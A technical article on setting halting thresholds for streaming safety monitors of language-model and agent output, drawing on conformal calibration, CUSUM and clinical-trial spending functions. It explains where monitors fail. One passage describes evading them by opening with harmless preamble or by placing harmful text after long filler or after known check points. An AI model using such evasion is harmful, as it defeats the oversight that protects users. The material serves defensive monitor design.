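| A | 1 | 0.75, 0.92, 0.95, 0.96 | 200 | 400 |
| B | 301 | 0.20, 0.78, 0.85, 0.88 | 100 | 500 (never halted) |
| C | 701 | 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.35 | 100 (never halted) | 100 (never halted) |

Cutting alpha from 2% to 0.5% delays the halt for answer A and makes the monitor miss answer B. The user sees 1,000 harmful tokens in total instead of 400. Neither threshold stops answer C, because its last score still mostly reflects 700 harmless tokens. A threshold low enough to stop it would also halt the gardener's answer.

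*HaloGuard 2.0* notes that when its monitor catches a harmful response, the system has already released the tokens between the onset of harm and the halt. For the most severe categories, it recommends holding back a short buffer of text. A 200-token buffer would hide all the harmful text in answers A and B at a threshold of 0.70. At 0.90, it would let through 200 harmful tokens of A and all 500 of B.

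Training a monitor to be more lenient can also make it miss more harm. An early HaloGuard experiment relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. The false positive rate halved, but the share of harm the monitor caught fell by 17 percentage points.

### Detecting a change partway through

Answer C is an example of a *change-point problem*. The scores follow one pattern until an unknown moment and a different one afterwards, and the monitor has to detect the change quickly without raising many false alarms.

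An average over the whole answer reacts slowly to a late change. The monitor in the earlier example flags 20% of harmless chunks and 60% of harmful ones. If it has flagged 10 of the first 50 chunks and then flags five harmful chunks in a row, the share flagged rises only from 20% to 27%.

The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this by discarding evidence of harmlessness. It starts at S_0 = 0 and updates at every look:

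S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t)

Here x_t is the natural log of the ratio of the new result's probability if the text is harmful to its probability if the text is harmless. The monitor halts when S_t reaches a threshold h. For the flagging monitor, a flag adds ln 3 = 1.10 to S_t and an unflagged chunk subtracts 0.69, but S_t never falls below zero.

In the table, harm starts at the sixth look and h is ln 20 = 3.00. The column without resets shows the logarithm of Wald's likelihood ratio.

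| Look | Result | CUSUM | Sum without resets | Share flagged so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No flag | 0 | −0.69 | 0% |
| 2 | No flag | 0 | −1.39 | 0% |
| 3 | Flag | 1.10 | −0.29 | 33% |
| 4 | No flag | 0.41 | −0.98 | 25% |
| 5 | No flag | 0 | −1.67 | 20% |
| 6 | Flag | 1.10 | −0.58 | 33% |
| 7 | No flag | 0.41 | −1.27 | 29% |
| 8 | Flag | 1.50 | −0.17 | 38% |
| 9 | Flag | 2.60 | 0.93 | 44% |
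| 10 | Flag | 3.70 | 2.03 | 50% |

The CUSUM crosses 3.00 at the tenth look. The sum without resets is still below 3.00 at that look because it fell by 1.67 during the harmless opening.

*SafeDream* (2026) applies the same recursion to conversations in which a user gradually steers a model towards harm. At each turn, it adds the risk score, as log-odds, to a running total and subtracts the average for benign conversations. Several mildly suspicious turns can then trigger an alarm that none of them would trigger alone.

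### Time between false alarms is not a false halt rate

The usual guarantee for CUSUM is a minimum *average run length*, the average number of looks before a false alarm if nothing ever changes. Setting h = ln γ makes this average at least γ, according to *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when a model can stop reasoning.

In the example, the average number of looks before a false halt is guaranteed to be at least 20, and it is about 100 if the chunks are independent. Even so, about 7% of harmless generations with ten looks would be halted, compared with 2.6% without resets. Ville's inequality limits the false halt rate to 5% at this threshold only if the sum never resets.

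The time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution when the threshold is high, as *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows for a class of detection procedures. This gives a rough conversion for a generation with n looks:

false halt rate ≈ 1 − e^(−n / average run length)

A monitor with an average run length of 100 would halt about 63% of harmless generations that it checks 100 times. To keep that figure at 1%, it needs an average run length of about 10,000. These estimates are less reliable if a few subjects cause most of the false alarms.

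Average run length suits a factory sensor that runs indefinitely and resumes after each alarm. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) also gives a technical reason for using it, since the probability of a false alarm is not well defined when the change time is unknown and not random. A stricter alternative, discussed in *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013), limits the probability of a false alarm within any block of m observations, which is closer to what a chatbot operator needs.

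Moen, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) explain in *gridcp* that a constant threshold usually works for controlling average run length, but limiting the chance of a false alarm over an endless stream typically requires a threshold that grows. Since a generation ends, a constant CUSUM threshold can still keep the false halt rate within alpha, but the operator has to calibrate it on complete harmless generations, as with any other halting rule. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) also calls for calibration on data, because resetting the sum stops it from being a true e-process.

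### How fast can a monitor react?

No detector can react instantly while keeping false alarms rare. A bound that Gary Lorden proved in 1971 says that, when false alarms are rare, the average delay is at least about

ln(average run length) / D

where D is the average evidence that each new observation provides once the change has happened. Because of the logarithm, going from an average run length of 100 to 10,000 only doubles the minimum delay.

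*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) compared this bound with real detectors on 2,700 generations, 943 of which contained at least one *hallucination*, a statement that the source material does not support. For an average run length of 100 tokens, the bound was about 1.3 tokens. The best detector, a neural network combined with CUSUM, took 11.5 tokens on average when it caught a hallucination, but it caught only 24% of them. A simpler detector that scored each token with a linear formula caught 31% and took 30.8 tokens on average. When each miss was counted as a delay until the end of the text, the average delay for the paper's detectors was 56 to 66 tokens.

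These detectors missed most hallucinations even though the limit on false alarms was very loose. Itkin's generations averaged about 120 tokens, so an average run length of 100 would interrupt about 70% of the clean ones if false alarms came at random. Limiting false halts to 1% of generations would require a per-token false-alarm rate about 120 times lower. Even a fourfold tightening, from an average run length of 50 to 200, lowered the linear detector's catch rate from 35% to 20% and increased its delay from 30.7 to 35.9 tokens.

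Better scores shortened the delay more than CUSUM did. Replacing the linear formula with a nonlinear one cut it by 12.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM cut it by another 4.5. Harmful text may be easier or harder to detect than hallucinations, so the exact delays may not carry over to safety monitors.

### Most harmful examples are harmful from the start

Many datasets contain few responses in which harm starts late, so a monitor can score well on them without learning to detect such harm. Of the 144,721 unsafe responses in HaloGuard's first training corpus, 2.2% had any safe text before the harm. Of the 813 unsafe responses that Kavumba and colleagues used to measure timing, 91% had the unsafe passage in their first sentence. The 92.6% on-time rate of their largest monitor is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles harm that starts later.

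HaloGuard used 332 matched pairs of responses to test a monitor trained on the first corpus. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe.

| Responses flagged | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the harmful one (correct) | 13.9% |
| Both | 45.8% |
| Neither | 40.4% |
| Only the safe one | 0% |

The monitor never flagged only the safe response, a mistake it would sometimes have made if it had been judging the responses. The designers concluded that it was judging the prompt, which the safe and harmful responses shared. In the harmful responses, its first flag came a median of 40 tokens before the harm. Raising the threshold of such a monitor does little to separate the two responses, because it reduces flags on the harmful one as well as the safe one.

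The retraining on matched pairs described earlier used a second corpus, in which about half of the unsafe responses start safely. In an early round of this work, a model trained further on that corpus detected 72.6% of harm that started partway through a response. Averaging its weights with the original model's reduced this to 47.6%, but raised the F1 score on six standard benchmarks from 76.3 to 81.0. The released monitor also uses an equal average of weights. A developer who chooses a monitor by its benchmark scores may therefore choose one that catches less late harm.

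Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, had human annotators mark the first unsafe token in 300 responses, chosen because the unsafe part was easy to locate. Two other monitors, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and one that Li and colleagues built, were trained on token-by-token labels and tended to fire before the harm appeared. Fang and colleagues attribute the early flags to individual keywords. A monitor that reacts to keywords will also stop harmless answers that contain them.

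Attackers can exploit a monitor that is weak at catching harm late in a generation. Mishra and colleagues warn that someone who knows when the checks happen could open with a harmless preamble or delay the harmful part until after a check. Attackers could evade an earlier version of HaloGuard by placing the harmful text after a long stretch of filler.

### Warning before an agent fails

An alarm on an agent is useful only if it leaves time to act. Huang and colleagues measured this time for PrefixGuard (released May 2026, revised September), which, as noted earlier, caught 56.1% to 93.0% of failed runs at a nominal false alarm rate of 10%. The average *lead*, the share of the run remaining at the first alert, was between 15% and 39%, depending on the benchmark, with missed runs counted as zero.

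These averages combine versions of the monitor trained to predict failure over different numbers of future steps. The table compares versions that predict failure within the next three steps with those that predict it at any later point.

| Benchmark | Caught: next 3 steps | Lead: next 3 steps | Caught: any later point | Lead: any later point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing) | 51.4% | 3.5% | 65.7% | 40.1% |
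| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 99.7% | 16.5% | 87.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench (mixed tasks) | 74.1% | 5.9% | 69.6% | 56.0% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 96.4% | 22.4% | 87.9% | 62.3% |

On three of the four benchmarks, predicting further ahead gave much earlier warnings but caught fewer failures. On WebArena, it gave earlier warnings and caught more failures. The false alarm rates in these eight cases ranged from 7.4% to 12.3%, so the comparisons are not exact.

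A monitor with a high catch rate can still raise alarms too late. In the same experiments, a simple anomaly detector caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but its average lead, the share of the run remaining when the alarm was raised, was only 4% to 8%. Because lead is measured to the end of the run rather than to the first serious mistake, even an alarm with a long lead can come after the agent has done harm, such as deleting files.

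### Forecasting harm

A monitor that forecasts harm, like Kavumba and colleagues' StreamGuard, can halt a generation before anything harmful appears. They trained it on the average harmfulness of 16 possible continuations, and also tried using the highest or lowest score instead. The table shows false positives on harmless answers that resemble unsafe ones, and timing on the 813 unsafe responses.

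| Training target | False positives | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 6.8% | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| Average score | 4.5% | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Lowest score | 4.1% | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% |

Using the lowest score instead of the average reduced false positives by only 0.4 percentage points (one or two of the roughly 370 harmless answers). But it raised the share of harmful responses caught late or missed from 7.4% to 17.6%.

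Even a monitor with perfect forecasts cannot distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones while their text is identical. If ten answers begin with the same words and three later turn harmful, the correct forecast of harm for that opening is 0.3. A threshold below 0.3 halts all ten answers, seven of them falsely, while a higher one lets all ten continue, so the monitor has to catch the three harmful ones later. An opening that usually leads to harmless text should get a low forecast, even in an answer that is about to turn harmful.

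The forecast also depends on which models write the training continuations. StreamGuard caught 93.8% of harmful responses on time when Llama 3 8B wrote them all, and 85.9% when Qwen2.5 7B did.

Forecasting can also prevent false halts. Existing monitors may block "how to overdose" in a discussion of preventing overdoses. In *FreoStream*, each flag prompts a reasoning module to predict the rest of the answer, and the system halts only if the module also classifies the answer as unsafe. This reduced the average rate of wrongly blocked answers on four benchmarks from 28.7% to 7.2%, while the share of successful attacks rose from 12.0% to 12.5%. However, the model keeps writing while the module runs, so the user may see more harmful text before the halt.

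### Why clearing a generation early is dangerous

Checking every generation to the end takes computing power, so an operator may want to stop checking those that look safe. Clinical trials do something similar with a *futility boundary*. If the results fall below it, the trial stops because the treatment is unlikely to prove effective.

Stopping for futility risks abandoning a treatment that works. Trial designers limit this with a *beta-spending function*, which works like an alpha-spending function but divides up beta, the accepted chance of missing a real effect. *Group Sequential Design for Non-Proportional Hazards* (2023) gives the equation for each futility threshold a_k, with all probabilities calculated as if the treatment works:

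P(no earlier stop and Z_k ≤ a_k) = β(t_k) − β(t_{k−1})

*Two-Stage Design with Sample Size Re-estimation Using gsDesign* (2026) gives an example in which beta, the chance of missing an effective treatment, is 20%. The function 0.2 × t^1.5 sets how much of that 20% may be used by the time a fraction t of the trial is complete. Halfway through, the amount is 0.2 × 0.5^1.5 = 7.07%. The designers therefore accept that, out of 1,000 trials of an effective treatment, about 71 will stop for futility at the halfway point and another 129 will end without a positive result.

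A futility rule can be *binding* or *non-binding*. With a binding rule, the designers assume that every trial below the boundary stops, which removes some false positives and lets them lower the threshold for success. But if investigators continue a trial that should have stopped, the false-positive rate can exceed alpha. *An introduction to group sequential methods* describes non-binding rules as more common. With these, the designers set the threshold for success as if the futility boundary did not exist, so investigators can ignore the boundary without pushing the false-positive rate above alpha. An operator who clears generations early can do the same by calibrating the halting threshold with every generation checked to the end.

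Ending the checks early because the score is low keeps the false halt rate under control, but not the miss rate. According to *Design and Analysis of group-sequential clinical trials* (2021), a strict futility rule may stop a trial of a slow-acting treatment before the benefit appears. Similarly, a monitor may stop checking before there is any evidence of harm. If it stopped checking answer C after the second look because the score was only 0.12, it would clear the answer 300 tokens before the harm began.

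Historical data can make early clearing look safer than it is if few of its harmful generations start safely. Suppose a monitor stops checking low-scoring generations after the second look. It misses 1% of the generations that are harmful from the first token and all of those that turn harmful after it stops checking. If 2.2% of harmful generations start safely and turn harmful later, as in HaloGuard's first corpus, the monitor misses about 3.2% of harmful generations, compared with about 52% if the share is 51.2%, as in the second corpus. Checking low-scoring generations less often is safer than not checking them at all, because the monitor can still catch harm that starts late.

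### Limiting the miss rate

An operator can limit the miss rate by swapping the two hypotheses. The null hypothesis becomes "this generation is harmful", and letting a harmful generation through becomes the type I error. The operator then applies the conformal procedure to the highest score from each of n harmful generations. The threshold is the kth lowest of these scores, where k = (n + 1) × beta, rounded down, and the monitor halts at any score at or above it.

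With 199 harmful generations and a beta of 5%, k is 10. The monitor then misses a new harmful generation only if that generation's highest score ranks among the lowest ten out of 200. The probability of this is at most 5%. The method needs at least 1/beta − 1 harmful generations, or 19 for a beta of 5%.

This limits misses but not delays. To limit both, the operator can record the highest score up to a deadline, such as 50 tokens after the harm begins. The threshold then limits the share of harmful generations that the monitor has not halted by the deadline. For this to work, someone must label where the harm begins, and the monitor must check often enough to meet the deadline. A monitor that checks every 200 tokens would have no score at token 50 for an answer that is harmful from the start.

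A single threshold may not meet both error limits. Suppose keeping false halts within alpha requires a threshold of at least 0.80, and keeping misses within beta requires a threshold of at most 0.60. The operator can accept more false halts or more misses, improve the monitor, or send generations that score between 0.60 and 0.80 to a second check.

A monitor can meet an overall limit on misses and still miss every generation that turns harmful late. If only 2.2% of the harmful calibration generations start safely, the monitor can miss all of them and still have an overall miss rate below 5%. Calibrating separately on harm that starts late avoids this, but requires enough examples of it.

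## How should the threshold change from one look to the next?

A monitor that halts 1% of harmless generations can make most of those false halts early or late. The timing does not change how many people lose a harmless answer, but it affects which harmful answers the monitor stops and how much of them users see. An operator controls the timing by setting a separate threshold for each look.

### Planning the false halts

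Alpha-spending functions divide alpha among the looks, but the usual thresholds assume normally distributed scores. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains that Slud and Wei proposed fixing the error for each look and then solving for the thresholds that produce it. An operator with recorded scores can keep the division of alpha and find these thresholds by sorting the scores and counting, without assuming a normal distribution.

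Suppose an operator has 10,000 harmless generations, an alpha of 1% and three equally spaced looks. The monitor may stop 100 of the generations. Three common spending functions divide them like this:

| Spending function | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien-Fleming type | 0 | 16 | 84 |
| Linear | 33 | 33 | 34 |
| Pocock type | 45 | 31 | 24 |

For the Pocock-type plan, the steps are:

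1. Sort all 10,000 generations by their score at the first look. The 45th highest score is the first threshold, and the monitor stops every generation that reaches it.
2. Remove those 45. Sort the other 9,955 by their score at the second look, and use the 31st highest as the second threshold.
3. Remove those 31. Sort the other 9,924 by their score at the third look, and use the 24th highest.

Suppose the second threshold comes out at 0.78, and 55 of the original 10,000 generations reach it at the second look. The monitor has already stopped 24 of them, so only the other 31 count as new halts. Removing the generations already stopped accounts for the correlation between looks, so the operator never has to estimate it.

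The plan also limits false halts on new traffic. By the same ranking argument as for the conformal quantile, and under the same assumptions, a new harmless generation has a 45/10,001 chance of a false halt at the first look. If it survives, it has a 31/9,956 chance of one at the second look, so its overall chance of a false halt there is (9,956/10,001) × (31/9,956) = 31/10,001. The third look adds 24/10,001, for a total just under 1%. This argument requires the operator to choose 45, 31 and 24 before seeing the scores.

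Setting the strictest thresholds by counting false halts requires a large sample. The O'Brien-Fleming-type function allows only 0.08 false halts per 10,000 generations at the first look, so an operator would need about 120,000 harmless generations to place a threshold there. With fewer, the monitor either cannot halt at the first look or allows slightly more false halts there than planned. Allowing one false halt in the sample is safer, because the monitor can then stop a flagrantly harmful opening.

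Real generations also differ in length, so a live monitor has to look at fixed token positions. If only 500 of the 10,000 generations last until the third look, 24 false halts there would stop 4.8% of those long generations. An operator can avoid this by limiting the share of running generations that each look may falsely halt, which allows fewer false halts at positions that few generations reach.

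### Scaling any shape to fit

Operators often want to use data to choose the threshold's shape, perhaps by trying several and keeping the one that catches the most harm. They must settle both the shape and the monitor before calibrating, so they split the harmless generations in two, using one part to choose the shape and the other to calibrate.

The operator uses the first half to settle on a boundary b_1, …, b_K, by any method. For each generation in the second half, the operator then records its largest excess over that boundary:

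largest excess = the maximum over all looks k of (score at look k − b_k)

Each generation is again reduced to a single number, so we can take the conformal quantile of these numbers as we did with the highest scores. If the quantile is h, the final threshold at look k is b_k + h.

The boundary for four looks might be 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.65. The gardener's scores of 0.15, 0.71, 0.34 and 0.12 are below it by 0.80, 0.09, 0.36 and 0.53, so the largest excess is −0.09. With 5,000 generations in the second half and an alpha of 1%, h is the 50th highest excess. If h is 0.02, adding it to the boundary gives thresholds of 0.97, 0.82, 0.72 and 0.67. The gardener's scores are all below these, so the gardener gets the whole answer.

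If the original boundary has a poorly chosen shape, the monitor misses harm or halts late, but the expected false halt rate still does not rise above alpha. Scaling moves all the thresholds together, so the number of false halts at each look may differ from the plan.

Adding the same amount at every look can also push a threshold above 1. If h were 0.06, the first threshold would be 1.01, which no probability can exceed. An operator can avoid this by working with log-odds, or by dividing each excess by the typical spread of harmless scores at that look.

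### Where a false halt buys the most

Any pattern of thresholds across looks can be set to meet the limit on false halts, so the operator can choose the one that prevents the most harm. Suppose the plan allows B false halts in total, with b_k of them at look k. Lowering the threshold at one look stops more harmful generations there but leaves fewer false halts for the other looks. If allowing the last false halt at look 1 prevents less expected harm than allowing one more at look 3 would, the operator should move it to look 3. When no such move helps, the last false halt allowed at each look prevents the same amount of expected harm. The exception is a look where even the first would prevent less than that amount, which should get no false halts.

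In symbols, let V be the expected harm prevented. The best plan satisfies

∂V/∂b_k = λ at every look with b_k > 0, and ∂V/∂b_k ≤ λ where b_k = 0

where λ is the harm prevented by the last false halt. If returns do not diminish steadily, several plans may meet this condition, and the operator has to compare them directly.

The next table applies the rule to invented numbers. All answers have 800 tokens, users read them as they are generated, and the monitor checks each answer at tokens 200, 400 and 600. In early-onset answers the harm starts at token 1, and in late-onset answers it starts at token 401. The table shows how many more harmful tokens the monitor prevents with each additional 20 false halts.

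| Onset and look | First 20 | Second 20 | Third 20 | Fourth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, look 1 | 18,000 | 12,000 | 7,200 | 4,200 |
| Early, look 2 | 10,000 | 5,600 | 3,200 | 2,000 |
| Early, look 3 | 4,400 | 2,200 | 1,400 | 800 |
| Late, look 1 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Late, look 2 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 400 |
| Late, look 3 | 8,000 | 4,800 | 2,800 | 1,800 |

The first entry is 18,000 because the monitor catches 30 harmful answers, each with 600 tokens still to come. To keep the example simple, each harmful answer can be caught at no more than one look. In practice, a later look might catch the same answer, so the operator should count only the tokens that a later halt would not have prevented.

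With 100 false halts to allocate, the operator picks the five most valuable batches. If all harm starts early, these are three batches at look 1 and two at look 2. If all harm starts late, they are one at look 2 and four at look 3. If the traffic contains both sets of harmful answers, the operator adds the matching rows and gets three batches at look 1 and one each at looks 2 and 3.

| False halts at looks 1, 2 and 3 | Early-onset tokens prevented | Late-onset tokens prevented | Total |
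|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 40, 0 | 52,800 | 4,000 | 56,800 |
| 0, 20, 80 | 18,800 | 19,400 | 38,200 |
| 60, 20, 20 | 51,600 | 10,800 | 62,400 |

Moving 20 false halts from look 2 to look 3 nearly triples late-onset protection and reduces early-onset protection only slightly. The best plan depends on the mix of early and late harm but not on how rare harm is overall, because halving every entry in the table doesn't change how the plans rank. The mix is hard to know, and it differed greatly between HaloGuard's two training corpora.

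The result also depends on whether the operator limits the number of false halts or the amount of harmless text lost to them. An early false halt destroys more of a harmless answer than a late one. In the early-onset example, the first batch at look 1 prevents about four times as many harmful tokens as the first batch at look 3, but it destroys 12,000 harmless tokens instead of 4,000. Per harmless token lost, look 1 prevents 1.5 harmful tokens and look 3 prevents 1.1. An operator who limits lost text therefore has much less reason to allow false halts early rather than late.

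### Weak evidence and overwhelming evidence

It may seem obvious that the looks with the strongest evidence should get the most false halts. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019) implies otherwise. It derives the best way to divide alpha among a sequence of separate hypotheses, when a researcher knows how likely each effect is and how strong it would be. If effect i has probability π_i and raises the z-score by μ_i on average, its share of the error is

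Φ( ln(π_i / λ) / μ_i − μ_i / 2 )

where the constant λ makes the shares add up to alpha.

The formula is for separate hypotheses rather than repeated looks at one generation, but it fits a monitor if each kind of harm is visible at only one look. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of harm, and λ is about 20 times π_i. The table compares the best split with an even split when both allow about 97 false halts per 10,000 harmless generations.

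| Average rise in z-score | Best threshold | False halts per 10,000 | Caught, best split | Caught, even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 2 | 0.6% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 2.50 | 62 | 31% | 21% |
| 4 | 2.75 | 30 | 89% | 88% |
| 6 | 3.50 | 2 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Most of the allowed false halts should go to looks where harm raises the score by a moderate amount, because lowering the threshold there catches the most additional harm. When harm raises the score by only 1, it is nearly hopeless to catch, so allowing more false halts achieves little. Harm that raises the score by 6 passes even a very high threshold. A look near the end of an answer may therefore need only a small share of the false halts if harm is unmistakable by then.

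The best split catches 55% of the harm and the even split 53%, so the overall gain is small. In this example, improving the score at the weaker looks would help far more than finding the best split of alpha.

### When the same score threshold suits every look

A constant score threshold is equivalent to Pocock's boundary only if harmless scores have the same distribution at every look, as trial z-scores do when the treatment has no effect. In the earlier example, where harmless scores varied most at the first look, all false halts under a constant threshold happen at that look, even earlier than under Pocock's boundary. If harmless scores spread out as the text grows, most false halts under the same threshold happen late.

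To imitate Pocock, the operator can convert each score to its rank among harmless scores at the same look, then apply one threshold to the ranks. A score of 0.60 at the third look might be as rare as 0.90 at the first. The operator still has to calibrate the threshold over whole generations. *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* proves that the total false alarm rate can exceed alpha if each look has its own threshold for the running highest score, set to allow a false alarm rate of alpha at that look. This happens whenever a harmless video's running highest score can cross an early threshold and still finish below the last one.

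A constant score threshold makes sense if a given score corresponds to the same probability of harm at every look. Suppose 75% of the running generations that score 0.75 are harmful at every look. Halting these generations stops three harmful ones for each harmless one. The right threshold at each look also depends on how much harm a halt can still prevent.

In the early-onset example, a halt at the third look prevents 200 harmful tokens. At a score of 0.75, there are three harmful generations for every harmless one, so halting prevents 3 × 200 = 600 harmful tokens per false halt. At the first look, 600 tokens remain, so halting one harmful generation per harmless one achieves the same ratio, which corresponds to a score of 0.50. At the second look, the matching score is 0.60. The threshold would therefore rise from 0.50 to 0.60 to 0.75, the reverse of O'Brien-Fleming.

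That calculation assumes that a harmful answer will continue to the end unless the monitor halts it now. If the monitor would catch it at the next look, halting now prevents only the next 200 tokens, and the right threshold is 0.75 at all three looks. The best early thresholds lie between the values for these two cases. The more likely the monitor is to eventually catch a harmful answer, the stronger the case for a constant threshold.

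### Why trial studies recommend opposite shapes

Two 2026 papers on clinical trials illustrate how the goal determines the way the threshold changes between looks. Ham, Jasin and Zhao (2026), in *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, call spending functions heuristics because they aren't derived from a principle of optimality. They simulate many trials with and without a real effect, then search by computer for the thresholds that minimise the average number of patients when the effect is real, while keeping false positives within the limit.

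In the paper's main example, a trial has up to 100 patients, three looks and a one-sided alpha of 5%. The average numbers of patients come from the paper, and the share of trials that stop at the first look follows from the design.

| Boundary | Error spent at look 1 | Real effects detected at look 1 | Average patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 4.5% | 88% | 38.2 |
| Pocock type | 2.3% | 81% | 40.1 |
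| Linear | 1.7% | 78% | 41.4 |
| O'Brien-Fleming type | 0.2% | 52% | 50.2 |

The optimised boundary spends nine-tenths of the error at the first look. But the effect is so strong that a single analysis of all 100 patients would detect it more than 99.9% of the time, which leaves little reason to save error for later looks. Ham and colleagues also set no meaningful limit on missed effects.

The advantage was smaller in a replay of a real trial of alerts about drugs that can damage the kidneys, where the outcome rate was 27% with the alerts and 31% without. Over 2,000 random orderings of the patients, the optimised boundary needed 2,491 patients on average and O'Brien-Fleming needed 2,666, a saving of about 7%. This may overstate the saving, because the boundary was designed using the effect observed in the finished trial.

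He et al. obtained the opposite result when they redesigned the German sepsis trial, because they wanted more power within a fixed maximum of 368 patients. With five looks, a constant posterior-probability threshold of 0.9920 gave 80.1% power. Raising the threshold to 0.9982 for the first two looks and lowering it to 0.9880 for the last three increased power to 83.4% with the same 2.5% error limit. It also increased the average sample size when the treatment worked, from 242 to 256 patients.

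Spending more of the false-halt allowance on early looks therefore helps a monitor halt sooner, while saving more for later looks helps it catch more harmful answers. It needs to do both, since users are exposed to all of the harm if it misses a harmful answer and to most of the harm if it halts late.

Some of the reasons clinical trials use strict early thresholds do not apply to monitors. *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs* (2025) explains that stopping a trial early leaves less information for weighing a drug's benefits against its risks, and that requiring a large observed effect compensates for this. A monitor only has to distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, not estimate how harmful an answer is before halting it, so strict early thresholds are useful to the extent that the openings of answers are ambiguous.

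Ham and colleagues' optimisation method could carry over to AI monitoring. It needs only sample paths with and without the effect, and an operator could supply these as recorded scores from harmful and harmless generations. The method would then minimise the number of harmful tokens shown instead of the number of patients, and the operator would scale the resulting thresholds on fresh harmless generations. But the method is slow, taking about 30 minutes to optimise the kidney trial with 2,000 simulated paths. Current software handles up to about ten looks well, so it could choose thresholds for a few blocks of text but not for every token.

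### Time-varying thresholds on robots

Researchers who monitor robots have tested thresholds that change over time. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (May 2026) uses a small neural network to score the risk that a robot arm will fail its task, based on the internal activations of the model that controls the arm.

The threshold comes from a version of the split method called a *functional conformal band*. The researchers use the first 30% of the successful calibration runs to calculate the average score at each step, μ_t, and a measure of the scores' spread, σ_t. For each remaining run, they find the largest value of (score − μ_t) / σ_t across all steps. The threshold at step t is μ_t + h × σ_t, where h is a high quantile of these largest values.

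The table compares this band with a constant calibrated threshold on simulated household tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failing runs caught and the share of successful runs left alone. The results are averages over alphas of 15%, 20% and 25%.

| Robot model and tasks | Constant threshold | Time-varying threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, tasks seen in training | 85.0% | 85.2% |
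| OpenVLA, new tasks | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| π0, tasks seen in training | 72.9% | 88.5% |
| π0, new tasks | 70.3% | 89.2% |

The changing threshold made almost no difference for OpenVLA but a large one for π0. Part of the gain may come from using more of the false halt allowance. The paper also reports accuracy weighted by how often runs succeed. Combining the two accuracy measures gives a rough estimate of failures caught and false halts, assuming π0's overall success rate of 84% applies to both groups of tasks. On new tasks, the changing threshold caught more failures than the constant one (about 85% against 43%) but caused more false halts (about 7% against 2%). On the training tasks, it caught more failures (about 83% against 54%) with fewer false halts (about 5% against 8%), so at least some of the improvement seems to come from the threshold's shape.

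The measured threshold was low at the start, where successful runs all looked alike, and higher in the middle, where they varied more, so its shape matched neither Pocock's nor O'Brien-Fleming's.

*REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on robot monitoring, compared six ways to set a changing threshold. Three used functional bands and three used *pointwise* thresholds, which take a separate quantile of the scores from successful runs at each step. For OpenVLA, with time measured as a fraction of the run, the pointwise version raised its first alarm 15% of the way through a failing run on average, compared with 45% for the band (missed runs count as 100%). But the pointwise version's balanced accuracy was 61.8%, compared with 74.4% for the band.

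Each pointwise threshold limits false alarms only at its own step, while the band limits them over the whole run, so the comparison does not mean that pointwise shapes are inherently faster. For a fair comparison, Liu and colleagues would have had to scale both shapes to the same overall false alarm rate.

They argue that a constant threshold ignores changes in the scores over time, but they did not test a constant threshold, so their results do not add to the evidence that changing thresholds are better. Their false alarm rates also varied widely. The complete monitor raises an alarm if either of two separately calibrated scores crosses its threshold, which can double the false alarm rate. In one test with a nominal false alarm rate of 15% for each score, the monitor raised false alarms on 21 of 75 successful OpenVLA runs (28%) and 3 of 90 successful π0 runs (3%).

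Two details of the calibration make the rate harder to predict. Liu and colleagues align past runs by their true length, but the length of a live run isn't known in advance, so the monitor uses the average length of past successes. The calibration therefore doesn't exactly reproduce the live rule. Also, for two of the three real-robot tasks, they had only 20 successful runs for calibration. About 14 of those set the width of the band, fewer than the minimum of 19 that a conformal guarantee needs at an alpha of 5%.

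### Choosing a shape for text

No published experiment appears to have applied Pocock or O'Brien-Fleming shapes to a monitor of text generation. Schirmer and colleagues, whose constant threshold performed well on language models, leave per-step thresholds to future work. They suggest setting them with Pareto testing, which finds promising settings on one part of the data and tests them on another. The recommendations in this table are therefore inferences from the allocation rule, the trial literature and the robot experiments.

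| Shape | Where it should work well | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Strict early, looser late | Ambiguous openings, late evidence, or text held back until the checks finish | Users read harm that starts at once |
| Even or early spending | Harm that starts at once and that users see immediately | Little allowance left for late harm |
| Constant score threshold | Scores that mean the same at every position | The noisiest look uses most of the allowance |
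| Shape measured from harmless scores | Harmless scores that vary much more at some looks than at others | Needs more data and ignores how much harm remains |

The best way to change the threshold depends heavily on whether users see the text as it is written. With three equal looks, the O'Brien-Fleming-type plan makes 84 of its 100 false halts at the end of the answer. If users have been reading along, a halt there prevents no exposure, so those 84 people lose their answers with almost no safety benefit. If the operator holds back the whole answer until it is finished, a halt at the end prevents as much harm as an early one, so it is sensible to wait for the full text. An agent that drafts a payment and sends it in its last step is similar, provided that the final look comes before the payment is sent.

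For a chatbot that streams its answers, a more reasonable starting point is to spread the allowed false halts evenly across the looks, or slightly toward the early ones, with none allocated to the last token. The operator can then scale this schedule and a constant threshold to the same false halt rate and compare them by replaying both over the same harmful generations. Because the constant threshold is simpler and needs less data, the operator should use a changing one only if it clearly reduces the number of harmful tokens shown.

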